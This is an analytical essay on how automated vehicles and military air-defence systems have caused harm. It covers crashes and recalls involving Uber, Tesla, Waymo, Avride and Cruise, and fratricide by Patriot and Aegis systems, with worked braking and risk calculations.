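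Volvo simulated the crash with 20 variations in how the woman walked, to show how the factory system would have responded. The automatic emergency braking would have started 1.4 seconds before the impact. The simulated car avoided her in 17 variations and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. In the 17, the car did not have to stop completely, because slowing down gave her time to walk out of its path.

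These results are probably somewhat optimistic. Volvo was testing its own product and assumed that the sensors worked perfectly. The car was travelling at about 43.6 mph when the AEB would have engaged, slightly above the system's 43 mph limit for handling pedestrians. Still, the NTSB concluded that switching off the AEB without fully replacing it had removed a layer of protection. Uber later moved its radars to another frequency and worked with Volvo on which system's braking command should take priority, so the incompatibility was an engineering problem the companies could solve.

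The operator was the remaining safeguard, but her phone was streaming a television show. She looked down about 6 seconds before the impact and looked up again about 1 second before it. Over the whole trip, she looked down towards the phone for 34% of the time the car was moving. She took hold of the steering wheel 0.02 seconds before the impact and braked 0.7 seconds after it. Four days later, a police officer drove the same car slowly towards the site in similar lighting and could see a stand-in pedestrian from 637 feet away. He knew what to look for, but 637 feet is far enough that an attentive operator would probably have had time to react, as the NTSB also found.

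The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause of the Tempe crash. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak oversight of its operators among the contributing factors, along with the pedestrian's decision to cross at that spot and Arizona's lax supervision of testing. Uber had stopped putting a second employee in each car a few months earlier, and it rarely checked the cabin videos. It relied on one person to catch errors that its software was likely to make, and people may not be able to reliably supervise any machine that seldom needs them.

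### When cameras lose sight of the road

The Uber car's sensors worked, but its software misused what they detected. An ongoing investigation of Tesla concerns vehicles whose cameras may not have detected the hazard. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, is a driver-assistance system, so the driver must watch the road and be ready to take over. In mid-2021, Tesla began moving from cameras and radar to cameras alone. It added "degradation detection" software, which is supposed to detect when glare, fog or dust impairs the cameras and warn the driver.

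The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator of vehicle safety, began investigating Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) system in October 2024 after a 2021 Model Y with FSD engaged struck and killed a pedestrian, according to *Feds Question Using Tesla FSD in Fog or Sun Glare*. In the crashes it has reviewed, NHTSA writes, FSD did not detect the poor visibility, or did not warn the driver about it, until immediately before the crash. Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions* also quotes the agency's finding that FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead, or had never detected it, in each of the additional crashes in Tesla's records.

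In these crashes, the software fails to detect the vehicle ahead and also fails to detect that its images have become too poor to rely on. The second failure makes the first more dangerous, because an image with too little detail to show a vehicle can produce the same output as an image of an empty road. The car then keeps its speed, and the driver has no reason to think anything is wrong.

There were nine such incidents when NHTSA stepped up its investigation, including one fatal crash and two with injuries, according to Just Auto's *NHTSA steps up Tesla FSD probe*. Tesla has since updated the degradation software and, by its own analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine if the cars had already had it. NHTSA (2026) is also examining six more recent incidents that may be related. Nine crashes among some 3.2 million vehicles do not give a crash rate, since nobody has published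 how far those vehicles drove with FSD engaged in poor visibility. The true number of incidents may be higher, because NHTSA believes limitations in Tesla's data could have led to under-reporting.

Jalopnik argues that radar would have helped, because glare and dust have little effect on it. Low sun can dazzle several cameras at once, but radar fails for different reasons, so its errors are more likely to be independent of theirs. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, has said instead that Tesla's cameras had become so good that radar was adding more noise than useful information. A noisy second sensor can cause false alarms, which is a reason to weigh its readings carefully, but leaving it out does not help a car whose cameras are dazzled. Extra sensors are not enough on their own, however. In the Tempe crash, radar was the first sensor to detect the woman, and the software still predicted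 her path wrongly.

The investigation is still open. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) records that on 18 March 2026 it became an engineering analysis, a more advanced stage that often comes before a recall. That July, the agency asked Tesla for more data in *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026). Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars*, published in October 2026, describes the analysis without reporting an outcome. NHTSA has raised concerns about how FSD performs in poor visibility but has not yet concluded that FSD has a safety defect.

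### Santa Monica: a child nobody could see

In January 2026, a Waymo car in Santa Monica hit a nine-year-old girl as she crossed between the car she had just left and a Chevrolet Suburban stopped in front of it. The Suburban probably hid her from the approaching Waymo, so better cameras or more consistent object labels would have made little difference. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) quotes Waymo as saying that its system detected the girl as soon as she began to emerge and braked hard from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before hitting her. Waymo also says that, according to its peer-reviewed model, a fully attentive human driver in the same situation would have hit her at about 14 mph.

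Waymo presents this as evidence that its system makes driving safer. If its figures are right, the system reacted faster than a person would have. But the comparison starts with both drivers already at 17 mph, and regulators are asking about what came before that. NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026) opened an investigation into whether the car "exercised appropriate caution" near an elementary school at drop-off time, with children, a crossing guard and double-parked vehicles nearby. The investigation will also cover whether the car obeyed speed limits and what it did after the impact.

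How much difference would a lower speed have made? Under steady braking, the starting speed v₀, the impact speed v₁, the deceleration a and the braking distance d are related by

v₀² − v₁² = 2ad

The right-hand side stays the same if a second car brakes equally hard over the same distance. With speeds in miles per hour, the left-hand side for the Waymo is 17² − 6² = 253. A car starting at 15 mph needs only 15² = 225 to stop, so it would have stopped before reaching her, with about a tenth of the distance to spare.

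This calculation assumes that the slower car starts braking at the same point on the road and brakes just as hard. It also relies on Waymo's figure for the impact speed, since the NTSB gives none in its preliminary account. The conclusion still holds if Waymo's figure is too low, as long as the real impact speed was below 8 mph (17² − 8² = 15²).

The same method works for Waymo's imaginary human. An impact at 14 mph gives 17² − 14² = 93, so this driver has only about 37% of the Waymo's braking distance. If both brake at 7 m/s², the human starts braking about 0.3 seconds later. Keeping each braking distance fixed and changing only the starting speed gives these impact speeds:

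| Starting speed (mph) | Impact speed with the Waymo's braking distance | Impact speed with the modelled human's braking distance |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 19 mph | 23 mph |
| 20 | 12 mph | 18 mph |
| 17 | 6 mph | 14 mph |
| 15 | Stops in time | 11 mph |
| 12 | Stops in time | 7 mph |
| 10 | Stops in time | 3 mph |
| 9 | Stops in time | Stops in time |

The table slightly understates the benefit of driving slowly, because a slower car also covers less ground before its brakes engage. Even by the table's figures, a human who had slowed to 11 mph on seeing the children would have hit the girl at about 5 mph, no faster than the Waymo did. Slowing by about 6 mph would thus have made up for the human's slower reaction. The Waymo would have stopped before reaching her if it had been driving 2 mph slower.

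The crash happened in a school zone with a 25 mph limit, about 40 feet past the end of a 15 mph zone, so the car was well below the limit. Many human drivers would have been going faster. In KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School*, Billy Riggs, who studies automated vehicles at the University of San Francisco, says that Waymos keep to the speed limit, unlike many people in school zones, and that the collision would have been much worse at a higher speed. The top row of the table supports this, since a car travelling at the legal limit and braking like the Waymo would have hit the child at 19 mph.

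The Waymo may have done better than a typical driver and still have been driving too fast. A careful driver drives below the speed limit when children are nearby. The car had just dropped off a passenger in front of the school, so it had information about where it was. Neither the NTSB nor NHTSA appears to have published a final finding on the crash.

### Choosing a speed before anything happens

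A car cannot crawl past every stopped vehicle in a city, because most of them hide nobody and the delays would add up. Near a school at drop-off time, though, a child is much more likely to step out, and slowing down takes little extra time. Compared with driving at 17 mph, covering 100 metres at 15 mph adds less than two seconds, and at 10 mph about nine. Even a small chance of a hidden child would justify that nine-second delay if it is weighed against the harm of a collision, as in the decision to brake.

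The choice of speed is separate from emergency braking, and a developer can get one right and the other wrong. A system with excellent reactions may still approach a hazard too fast to avoid it. The Uber car, by contrast, had ample room to brake at 45 mph but did not do so in time.

An automated car can also create risk before any emergency, for example by passing a stopped school bus. Drivers must stop because children walk out from around the bus, often where an approaching driver cannot see them, and a car that doesn't stop depends entirely on its brakes if a child appears. Blad reports that the school district in Austin, Texas, documented 23 incidents in which Waymos illegally passed stopped buses, and that the incidents continued after the company updated its software in a December 2025 recall. Atlanta's schools recorded nine. Riggs, who has looked into the Austin cases, says Waymo was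 not entirely at fault in all of them.

In October 2026, NHTSA opened a review of a petition alleging that Tesla's driverless taxis speed in school zones (*Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones*, 2026). The petitioner supplied links to three videos, and the agency lists no crashes. It has not yet decided whether the allegation merits a full investigation.

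## When does the avoiding manoeuvre itself cause the harm?

A car that brakes or swerves forces the people around it to react, and sometimes they cannot react in time. The manoeuvre can then cause a collision, whether or not the original hazard was real.

### Braking for nothing

Cars sometimes slow sharply on a clear road, which drivers call phantom braking. The likely causes differ by sensor. An ordinary camera does not measure distance, so the software has to infer it from the image, and a sharp-edged dark shadow can look like the base of a solid object. Radar measures distance and closing speed well, but many car radars measure height poorly, so an overpass can look like a large stationary object straight ahead. Designers can make the software ignore stationary radar echoes, but then it may also ignore a stopped lorry.

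Even when the software correctly detects an oncoming lorry, it can misjudge the lorry's path on a bend. If it projects both vehicles forward in straight lines, the lorry seems to be heading into the car's lane. There is also very little time to check, because if both vehicles are travelling at 55 mph and are 100 metres apart, the time to collision is two seconds.

The driver behind sees a clear road too, and has no reason to expect the braking. If she brakes exactly as hard as the car in front, but a moment later, the gap between them shrinks by

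gap lost = speed reduction × delay

Suppose a car travelling at 70 mph brakes for a false alarm. Another car is following one second (31 metres) behind at the same speed, and its driver takes 1.5 seconds to react. If the front car slows by 20 mph and then holds its speed, the gap shrinks by 13 metres and the cars do not collide. If the front car brakes to a stop, the following driver needs a gap of 47 metres to avoid hitting it. With both cars braking at 7 m/s², they collide at a relative speed of about 23 mph. The harm from a false alarm depends heavily on how much speed the front car loses before the software or its driver cancels the braking.

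In February 2022, NHTSA opened an investigation into 354 complaints about Tesla's Model 3 and Model Y (*Unexpected Brake Activation*, 2022). The complaints concerned adaptive cruise control and the driver-assistance features built on it, which are separate from automatic emergency braking (AEB). Drivers typically described losing 10 to 20 mph over one to three seconds at highway speed, often on sunny roads with shadows. Most pressed the accelerator to override the braking. NHTSA identified no collisions and closed the investigation without action in June 2026 (*Unexpected Brake Activation*, 2026). It reasoned that the braking had not shortened the gap to the vehicles behind enough to cause a collision. The agency added that closing the case did not rule out a safety defect.

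NHTSA also noticed that some of the behaviour in Tesla's data coincided with the company's move away from radar in mid-2021. Radar may have helped the software ignore shadows, but the agency did not conclude that the switch caused the braking. Tesla released two software updates to address the problem in early 2022, and reports later fell to 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and 3 in the first half of 2026. The updates probably helped, but complaints had also risen and fallen with publicity, so the fall in reports may overstate the improvement.

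NHTSA's Honda investigations concern automatic emergency braking (AEB) itself, which can brake much harder. In April 2024, NHTSA moved its inquiry into the Accord and CR-V to an engineering analysis, according to the insurance trade publication Carrier Management (2024). The agency did the same for the Insight and Passport in January 2025 (NHTSA, *Inadvertent Automatic Emergency Braking*, 2025).

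| Vehicles | Number covered | Reports | Alleged crashes | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla Model 3 and Model Y | 695,000 | 25,900 | 0 | Closed June 2026, no action |
| Honda Accord and CR-V | About 3 million | 2,876 | 47 | No published outcome found |
| Honda Insight and Passport | 295,125 | 475 | 3 | No published outcome found |

The reports combine complaints to the regulator with complaints in the manufacturers' records. Owners sent 1,182 of the Tesla complaints directly to NHTSA. These counts cannot give a crash rate, because drivers are more likely to report an incident that ended in a crash, and companies record complaints differently. Still, the Accord and CR-V reports also include 93 incidents of needless braking that involved injuries.

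Honda told NHTSA that some customers might not understand the system's limits. The agency noted that many owners said dealers could not reproduce the braking or called it normal. A false alarm that depends on a particular shadow or bend would be hard to reproduce in a workshop, so a dealer's failure to reproduce it is weak evidence that nothing happened.

American Honda told dealers in *Product Update* (2026), a bulletin dated 24 July, that "software programming issues" could cause unexpected deceleration in certain Accords and CR-Vs. A second version of *Product Update* (2026), issued a week later, presents the software as a way "to enhance driver experience" by changing when and how much the car slows. Honda has also won a class action over the braking, eight years after the first owners sued. According to CarComplaints.com's *Honda Wins Phantom Braking Lawsuit Trial*, Honda argued that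 an imperfect system can still prevent collisions and that occasional problems do not make it legally defective. The verdict settles the owners' claims in the states the trial covered, but it does not decide whether NHTSA should seek a recall.

In a driverless car, nobody can press the accelerator to cancel the braking. According to a report carried by NADA, the US car dealers' association, two Zoox vehicles driving themselves braked suddenly and motorcyclists ran into them from behind. Cruise, then General Motors' driverless taxi company, recalled 1,194 vehicles because their software could brake unexpectedly when a vehicle or cyclist approached from the rear, according to *Software may cause unexpected braking* (2024), a summary of the recall. Braking at that moment shortens the gap the person behind needs to stop. NHTSA requested the recall after an investigation that included data on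 7,632 hard-braking events, according to Smart Cities Dive, a trade publication, and closed the case once Cruise had filed the recall.

### Swerving into someone else

At higher speeds, steering can avoid an obstacle when it is too late to stop. Moving a car sideways by w metres, at a steady sideways acceleration a, takes √(2w/a) seconds at any forward speed. Moving 2 metres at 5 m/s² takes about 0.9 seconds. At 40 mph, a car covers 16 metres in that time but needs 23 metres to stop. At 60 mph, it covers 24 metres during the swerve and needs 51 metres to stop.

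But the car is still moving sideways when it clears the obstacle. Steering back just as hard stops that motion over another 2 metres, so the car moves 4 metres sideways in all, more than the width of a typical American highway lane (about 3.7 metres). The car has in effect changed lanes in less than two seconds, which gives a driver in the next lane very little time to make room. Airliners' collision-avoidance systems coordinate by radio so that one aircraft climbs while the other descends, but cars on ordinary roads generally have no equivalent.

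Avride, which has offered rides in its automated cars through Uber in Dallas since December 2025, has recalled software that could steer the cars into occupied lanes. In May 2026, NHTSA opened an investigation into about 200 Avride vehicles, *Automated Driving System (ADS) conflict avoidance, driving behavior competence and assertiveness* (2026). It covered 16 crashes in Dallas and Austin, with one alleged minor injury. Videos showed some cars changing lanes into the path of nearby vehicles, or directly into them. Others failed to slow for traffic ahead or hit stationary objects that partly blocked the lane. The agency wrote that the cars' performance might indicate "inappropriate assertiveness and insufficient competence".

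The crashes therefore included both bad lane changes and failures to avoid something ahead. NHTSA gives no count for each type and does not explain why the cars changed lanes. Platform Aeronaut's *Report 31101-14150* reproduces part of Avride's description of one of the Dallas crashes, in February 2026. The Avride car was in slow traffic in the right-hand lane and began to move left while a pickup truck was passing it in the lane to its left. The crash report lists a speed of 2 mph, property damage and no injuries. Nothing in the description suggests an emergency, so this may have been an ordinary lane change that went wrong.

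Avride's later recall, in August, covered the software on 223 vehicles and more clearly involved evasive steering. According to the company's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E059* (2026), the software could steer abruptly "in response to a developing traffic conflict" without yielding to a vehicle in the next lane or keeping a safe distance from it. Avride attributes this to inaccurate manoeuvres that the software could carry out "with high confidence", so a rule that allowed swerving only when confidence was high would not have stopped them.

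An operator sat in the driver's seat in all 16 crashes. Avride acknowledges that the car could move sideways with too little warning for the operator to prevent a collision, even when it was indicating. An operator watching the road may see the hazard and expect the car to brake, and will find out that it is steering instead only when it starts to move sideways.

The updated software restricts which lanes the car may enter and blocks a lane change when it detects a potential conflict. Avride says this fixed the problem on all its cars by 27 April 2026, before NHTSA opened its investigation, though the company reached that conclusion only after a review in August. It has since begun adding a collision warning for operators in case the problem returns. The recall covers sideways movements, so it does not address every crash in which a car failed to slow. If the software blocks a swerve, the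 car can only brake, and must start braking earlier.

### Avoiding one hazard and entering another

Waymo's cars avoided some freeway hazards by driving into lanes closed for construction. In June 2026 the company recalled the software on 3,871 vehicles capable of driverless freeway travel. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo says the cars could enter construction zones at speed because the software was "inappropriately prioritizing the avoidance of other freeway hazards", had failed to recognise the zone, or both.

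A car's planning software typically compares several possible paths and chooses the one with the lowest predicted cost. In a simple version, it multiplies the probability of each bad outcome by a weight for how bad that outcome is, and adds up the results. Suppose another vehicle is cutting in, and staying in the lane carries a 2% chance of a collision, which has a weight of 100. The car could avoid that vehicle by moving between the cones into a closed lane. These invented figures show how the choice can change:

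| What the software assumes | Cost of staying in the lane | Cost of entering the closed lane | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% sure of the closure, weight 10 | 2% × 100 = 2 | 90% × 10 = 9 | Stay |
| 90% sure of the closure, weight 2 | 2% × 100 = 2 | 90% × 2 = 1.8 | Enter |
| 15% sure of the closure, weight 10 | 2% × 100 = 2 | 15% × 10 = 1.5 | Enter |

The car makes the same mistake if engineers give the closure too little weight or if the software fails to recognise it. Waymo's wording is consistent with either cause, and its filing does not explain how the software ranks hazards. A strict order of priority can cause a similar failure: if avoiding vehicles always comes before obeying closures, the car would enter a closed lane to avoid even a tiny chance of touching another vehicle.

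A closed lane may also seem safer than it is because it has no traffic. The workers, machinery or missing road surface may be farther ahead, beyond the sensors' range. The software then compares the collision risk it has estimated for the open lane with a lane that appears empty, without any estimate of the risk from those hazards.

On 11 and 19 April, in six events, Waymo's cars drove past closed-ramp signs into planned construction zones in Phoenix. The company restricted freeway driving until it had improved how the cars recognised and responded to closures. On 18 May, seven of its cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes under construction. The first changes either had not covered the situation in the Bay Area or had not worked well enough there. The filing describes no collisions in either city.

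Waymo restricted freeway driving again and began updating the cars on 16 June. The new software is better at recognising construction zones and prioritises them more appropriately over other hazards. It also slows the car when it detects that the car may be in one, which helps even when the software is unsure. Waymo also changed its procedures for planned closures and gave its remote assistants more scope to help a car that enters one. Freeway service began to resume on 25 June.

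A software update can reach every car within days, but it may not fix the problem. Waymo issued a recall because its cars were passing stopped school buses. In November 2026, NHTSA opened a review of that remedy because most of the reported incidents it had identified happened after the update was complete.

### After the crash

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to review its conduct and the engineering consultancy Exponent to find the technical causes. Quinn Emanuel's clients include both Cruise and GM, according to Smith (2024), a legal scholar's early commentary on the review. Koopman (2024) is an outside researcher's safety analysis, but it relies mainly on the two firms' reports, so most of what the public knows about the crash comes from work that Cruise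 paid for.

Exponent found that, before the first collision, the Cruise car had correctly detected, classified and tracked both the woman and the vehicle that hit her, according to IoT M2M Council's *Accident report slams Cruise leadership*. The car then struck her at 18.6 mph, according to Smart Cities Dive, and stopped.

The software then misclassified the crash as a side collision. Exponent identified three errors, which Carrier Management lists: the software failed to detect where the woman was, misidentified which part of the car had hit her, and had the car's own position wrong. The car was programmed to pull over after a side collision, so it set off towards the outermost lane with the woman pinned underneath. Fortune (2024) reported that it dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres), causing severe injuries. She survived.

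Cruise says California suspended its driverless permits on 24 October, partly because the company failed to disclose the dragging in a meeting the morning after the crash. Two days later Cruise stopped driverless service everywhere, and in November it recalled the software on 950 vehicles. In the defect description quoted by NHTSA, Cruise writes that the car may try to pull over "when a pullover is not the desired post-collision response", and that this could happen after a collision with a pedestrian low on the ground in the car's path. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086* locates the fault in the collision detection subsystem, which also influenced what the car did after a collision.

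Engineers often require an automated car to stop safely when it cannot continue, but the safe action depends on the situation. After a light knock from the side, the car should usually pull over, because standing in traffic may cause another crash. After hitting a pedestrian, it should stay where it is until someone has located the pedestrian. On a railway crossing, staying there could kill everyone on board. If the instruction is only to "stop safely", the software must identify which of these situations the car is in, and Cruise's software identified it incorrectly.

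The choice between moving and staying can be written in the same way as the choice to brake. Let q be the probability that someone is under the car or beside its wheels, and r the probability that another vehicle will hit the car if it stays. Moving is better only if

q × harm from moving < r × harm from staying

If the two harms are equally bad and r is 1%, the car should move only when the chance that someone is underneath is below 1%. It needs positive evidence that the space is clear. Its sensors may not be able to detect a person under the car, so detecting nothing there is weak evidence that nobody is present.

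The car also had more time to make this decision than it had to brake. Once a car is stationary, waiting a few more seconds usually adds little risk, unless fast traffic is approaching or there is a fire. The car can use that time to check its sensor data or have a remote assistant look. If its recent tracking history shows a pedestrian directly in front of it just before an impact, and the sensors cannot find her afterwards, the software should treat the space under the car as possibly occupied.

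In these cases, the software responded to a real or falsely detected hazard without fully accounting for who else the response would affect, such as a rider close behind, a driver alongside or a worker beyond the cones. Cruise's car endangered the person it had just hit, although its software had tracked her correctly until moments before.

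## Why do defensive weapons hit friends and civilians, or miss real attacks?

Defensive weapons fail for many of the same reasons as collision avoidance systems in cars, but people are usually more involved in the decision. In most well-documented cases of these weapons hitting friends or civilians, someone authorised the shot, so investigators had to work out how much of the error came from the machine and how much from the people using it.

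### How Patriot divides the work

A Patriot battery has a radar, several launchers and a control van, where the crew watch the radar picture on screens. The software builds tracks and classifies each one by comparing its speed, height and path with stored criteria. It then shows a symbol for the type of object, ranks the threats by urgency and recommends which to engage. In the cases below, it used fixed rules, not machine learning.

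The software does all of this both in semi-automatic mode, where an operator must authorise each launch, and in automatic mode, where an operator can only stop a launch. A misclassified aircraft therefore gets the same wrong symbol in either mode. The operator's judgement in semi-automatic mode helps only if the operator has information the software lacks, such as which route friendly aircraft are using, and has time to apply it.

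*Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) describes how the job of Patriot crews changed over 25 years. (MANPRINT is the Army's programme for fitting equipment to the people who operate it.) The Army first meant Patriot to shoot down aircraft, and operators controlled much of the process themselves. After the 1991 Gulf War, the Army used it mainly against ballistic missiles, and engineers kept adding automation. Crews gradually became supervisors of software, but their training and procedures did not change to match.

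In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the Patriot missile system's task was to stop ballistic missiles. The Defense Science Board notes that it had no assigned role against aircraft but could defend itself against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's signal. A Patriot battery shot down a friendly jet under this self-defence role.

### The Tornado

On 23 March 2003, an American Patriot battery shot down a Royal Air Force Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait from a mission over Iraq, killing both men on board. The battery's screen had shown the jet as an anti-radiation missile coming straight at the crew. They sent an identification friend-or-foe (IFF) challenge, got no reply and fired. Britain's Ministry of Defence, which investigated the loss, says the battery crew had about a minute to decide.

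The board found that Patriot's criteria for an anti-radiation missile were very broad, covering the many types in use around the world, not just those Iraq might have. Criteria that broad also fit some aircraft, because a fast jet descending towards its base can briefly fly much like a missile.

IFF should have corrected the mistake, but the board concluded that the Tornado's IFF had probably failed without its crew knowing. The battery had not loaded the codes for Mode 1, a simple unencrypted form of IFF, so it could use only the encrypted Mode 4. The battery's communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so its operators contacted headquarters by radio through a neighbouring battery and could not see which aircraft were flying where across the wider area.

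The board thought that if the crew had waited, the Tornado's path would probably have changed enough for the software to reclassify it. Waiting would have been dangerous if the symbol had correctly indicated a missile, but there were good reasons to doubt it. Many friendly jets were flying home through that airspace, and Iraq's air force, which would normally have had to launch such a missile, had stayed on the ground. The crew had trained to recognise generic threats, not to judge which threats were likely in Iraq or to spot false alarms.

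The Army already had evidence of this kind of error in the software. Hawley writes that a series of operational tests had shown Patriot misclassifying tracks. Later software upgrades did not fully fix the problem, and crews' training and procedures did not include the warnings. Users still believed that Patriot would not confuse an aircraft with a missile. Hawley argues that, in one sense, the operators did what the Army had trained them to do.

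### Nine missiles and 41,000 flights

The Defense Science Board reviewed Patriot's performance in the war after the loss of the Tornado and, in April, the Navy F/A-18. It identified three shortfalls.

One problem was that Mode 4 of the identification friend or foe (IFF) system "performed very poorly", as it had in many training exercises. The panel was puzzled that nobody had shown enough resolve to fix it. Another problem was that Patriot batteries, airborne radar aircraft and Aegis ships could not reliably exchange tracks or tell when two of them were tracking the same object. A battery could be "very much alone", and in some cases even its link to its own battalion was weak.

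The panel also criticised how the Army ran Patriot. The operating protocol was largely automatic, and the Army trained operators to trust the software. That would suit a heavy missile attack, but in the 30 days of war there were more than 4,000 friendly flights for every enemy missile. With so many friendly aircraft in the air, a battery badly needs an independent way to check how the software has labelled a target. Identification friend or foe (IFF) and the shared air picture should have provided one, but both were weak.

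The fratricide rate depends heavily on whether it is calculated per engagement or per flight. Hawley counts 11 engagements by American Patriot units, of which 2 were fratricides, or 18%. With so few engagements, that rate is very uncertain, and a standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 2% to 52%. Across all 41,000 coalition flights, the rate is about 1 in 20,000. The rate per engagement matters to a commander deciding whether to trust a launch recommendation, while the rate per flight matters to a pilot deciding whether to worry about one more flight.

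Patriot engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it was defending, and the panel judged eight of those engagements successful and the ninth probably so. Holding fire on the two jets would have done no harm, but a rule strict enough to protect them might have delayed some of the nine missile engagements, though the published evidence does not show how many.

In a third friendly-fire incident, the crew of an American aircraft fired on a Patriot battery that they believed was an enemy missile system. This complicates the case against automation because Patriot's software did not choose the target, although the same lack of shared information may have contributed. The panel cautions that such incidents often leave too little data to establish their exact causes, and its full report is classified.

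### USS Gettysburg: what silence means

In the early hours of 22 December 2024, US Navy F/A-18s were returning to the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. Hours earlier the carrier's strike group had attacked Houthi targets in Yemen, and the Houthis had responded with drones and cruise missiles. The cruiser USS Gettysburg was in charge of the group's air defence. Its crew mistook two of the returning jets for anti-ship cruise missiles and fired at both.

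The two men in the first jet ejected and survived. The second missile passed one or two aircraft lengths behind its target. The Gettysburg also targeted a third jet but did not fire, according to Air Force Times.

The Navy released its investigation in December 2025, and The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* quotes its findings on the ship's equipment. The IFF system intermittently showed out-of-date information, failed to display encrypted replies, or failed to match them with the ship's other data. Link 16, the radio network that ships and aircraft use to share their positions, had deteriorated over the previous weeks and went down for about three hours that evening. The Gettysburg had reduced its radar coverage while its helicopter landed and restored it only shortly before the shooting. The radar aircraft overhead had radar problems too.

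The watchstanders, the sailors on duty at the consoles, did not know that IFF was not working. This matters because the meaning of a missing reply depends on how often friendly aircraft fail to reply. Suppose that, among tracks that look alike on radar, there are 20 friendly aircraft for every missile, and that a missile never replies. With these invented figures, the chance that a silent track is a missile falls steeply as IFF gets worse:

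| Friendly aircraft whose reply does not appear | Chance that a silent track is a missile |
|---|---|
| 1% | 83% |
| 10% | 33% |
| 50% | 9% |
| 100% | 5% |

Suppose a crew believes that IFF misses 1% of friendly replies, when it really misses half. If IFF registers no reply from a contact, the crew would think there was an 83% chance that the contact was hostile, when the real chance was 9%.

Observers on the Gettysburg also thought that all the friendly aircraft had already landed, according to Air Force Times. If that were true, any unidentified track heading for the ships would almost certainly be hostile. The ship's systems had tagged the two jets as "unknown" instead of "friendly". It is unclear from press accounts of the redacted investigation whether software or a person first labeled them cruise missiles.

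The ship was also poorly prepared to work with the carrier. It had spent only 7 of the previous 45 days with the strike group and had taken no part in planning the attack on the Houthis. Its captain was surprised when the strike group reassigned strike jets to air defence, and called his superiors to say he was concerned.

After the shooting started, the strike group's military lawyer noticed friendly markings on what the group had believed was a missile, and someone said over the radio, "Stop shooting at us." The officer in charge of the watch gave no order to hold fire for almost five minutes. The Gettysburg had launched both missiles within about a minute, so only an almost immediate order could have protected the second jet.

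The investigators judged the captain's decision to fire "wrong when measured against the totality of information available", and called it neither responsible nor prudent. They also found that people at several levels could have prevented it. The fleet commander, Vice Admiral George Wikoff, wrote that he had failed to assess how much risk had built up in the strike group.

A person made the decision, but with faulty equipment. A senior Navy officer told reporters that the IFF interoperability fault was "not just a cruiser issue" but existed "across the board", according to The War Zone. If the Navy had blamed only the captain, other ships would have kept the same fault. The Navy says it has spent over $55 million since the incident on correcting Aegis deficiencies and has started 15 training initiatives. Officials said the software work was still under way, and the Navy has not published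 test results that would let outsiders judge the fixes.

### When the data were right

On 3 July 1988, another American cruiser, USS Vincennes, shot down an airliner even though the ship's sensors were working. Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that military aircraft also used. Seven minutes later, the cruiser destroyed the Airbus with two missiles, killing all 290 people on board.

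The Navy's investigation, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, compared the crew's reports with the data the Aegis system had recorded. The aircraft was climbing and sending a civilian IFF code, but crew members reported that it was descending towards the ship, as an attacking fighter might. One operator also reported a military code associated with Iranian F-14 fighters. He had left his IFF equipment checking the Bandar Abbas area while the airliner flew on, so he had probably picked up the code from an aircraft on the ground there.

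Fogarty concluded that stress and "unconscious distortion of data" might have played a major role. The crew expected an attack, and once someone had called the aircraft an F-14, others interpreted later information to fit that identification. The captain of a nearby frigate, USS Sides, had already judged the same aircraft to be no threat.

The machine's design still contributed. The large displays that the captain used did not show altitude, so someone had to read it from a smaller screen and compare successive readings to tell whether an aircraft was climbing. A busy crew could easily misread correct data this way. But the software had not classified the airliner as an F-14, and the captain authorised the shot, so it would be hard to blame automatic targeting for these deaths.

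A set-up error can also make a civilian aircraft look like a threat. On 8 January 2020, an Iranian air-defence unit shot down Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 near Tehran, killing 176 people. Iran had fired missiles at American forces in Iraq hours earlier and was expecting retaliation. Its civil aviation authority later reported that the unit's crew had moved their launcher without correctly realigning it, so the directions it displayed were off by about 107 degrees. The airliner, which was leaving Tehran's airport, therefore seemed to be approaching from elsewhere. The operator could not reach his command centre and fired without permission. This is Iran's own account, and Canada, which lost many citizens, has criticised Iran for disclosing too little evidence.

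### Three F-15Es over Kuwait

In the most recent large loss, three American F-15E fighters went down over Kuwait on 2 March 2026, during the war with Iran. All six crew members ejected safely. *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026), a statement from CENTCOM, the American command for the Middle East, attributed the loss to "Kuwaiti air defenses" and described attacks by Iranian aircraft, missiles and drones at the time. However, the incident may not have involved a ground-based weapon.

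Many people first suspected that a Patriot battery had shot down the three U.S. F-15Es. The Wall Street Journal then reported that a Kuwaiti F/A-18 pilot had shot down all three, according to ThePrint's *Not Patriot air defence system but Kuwaiti F/A-18 shot down 3 American* (2026). Ryan's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Suspected in Downing of Three U.S. F-15Es* reports that people familiar with the incident also told Air & Space Forces magazine that at least one Kuwaiti fighter had fired the missiles. It adds that officials' early statements had not specified whether the missiles came from the ground or from an aircraft. "Air defences" can include fighters, so the official statement and the press reports do not necessarily conflict.

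The evidence for the pilot's role is still thin. Binnie (2026), in *Iran conflict 2026*, calls the Wall Street Journal's account uncorroborated. He also reports that Iranian pilots, speaking on state television with their faces hidden, claimed their own low-level raid on an American base had caused the confusion. They had an obvious interest in taking credit.

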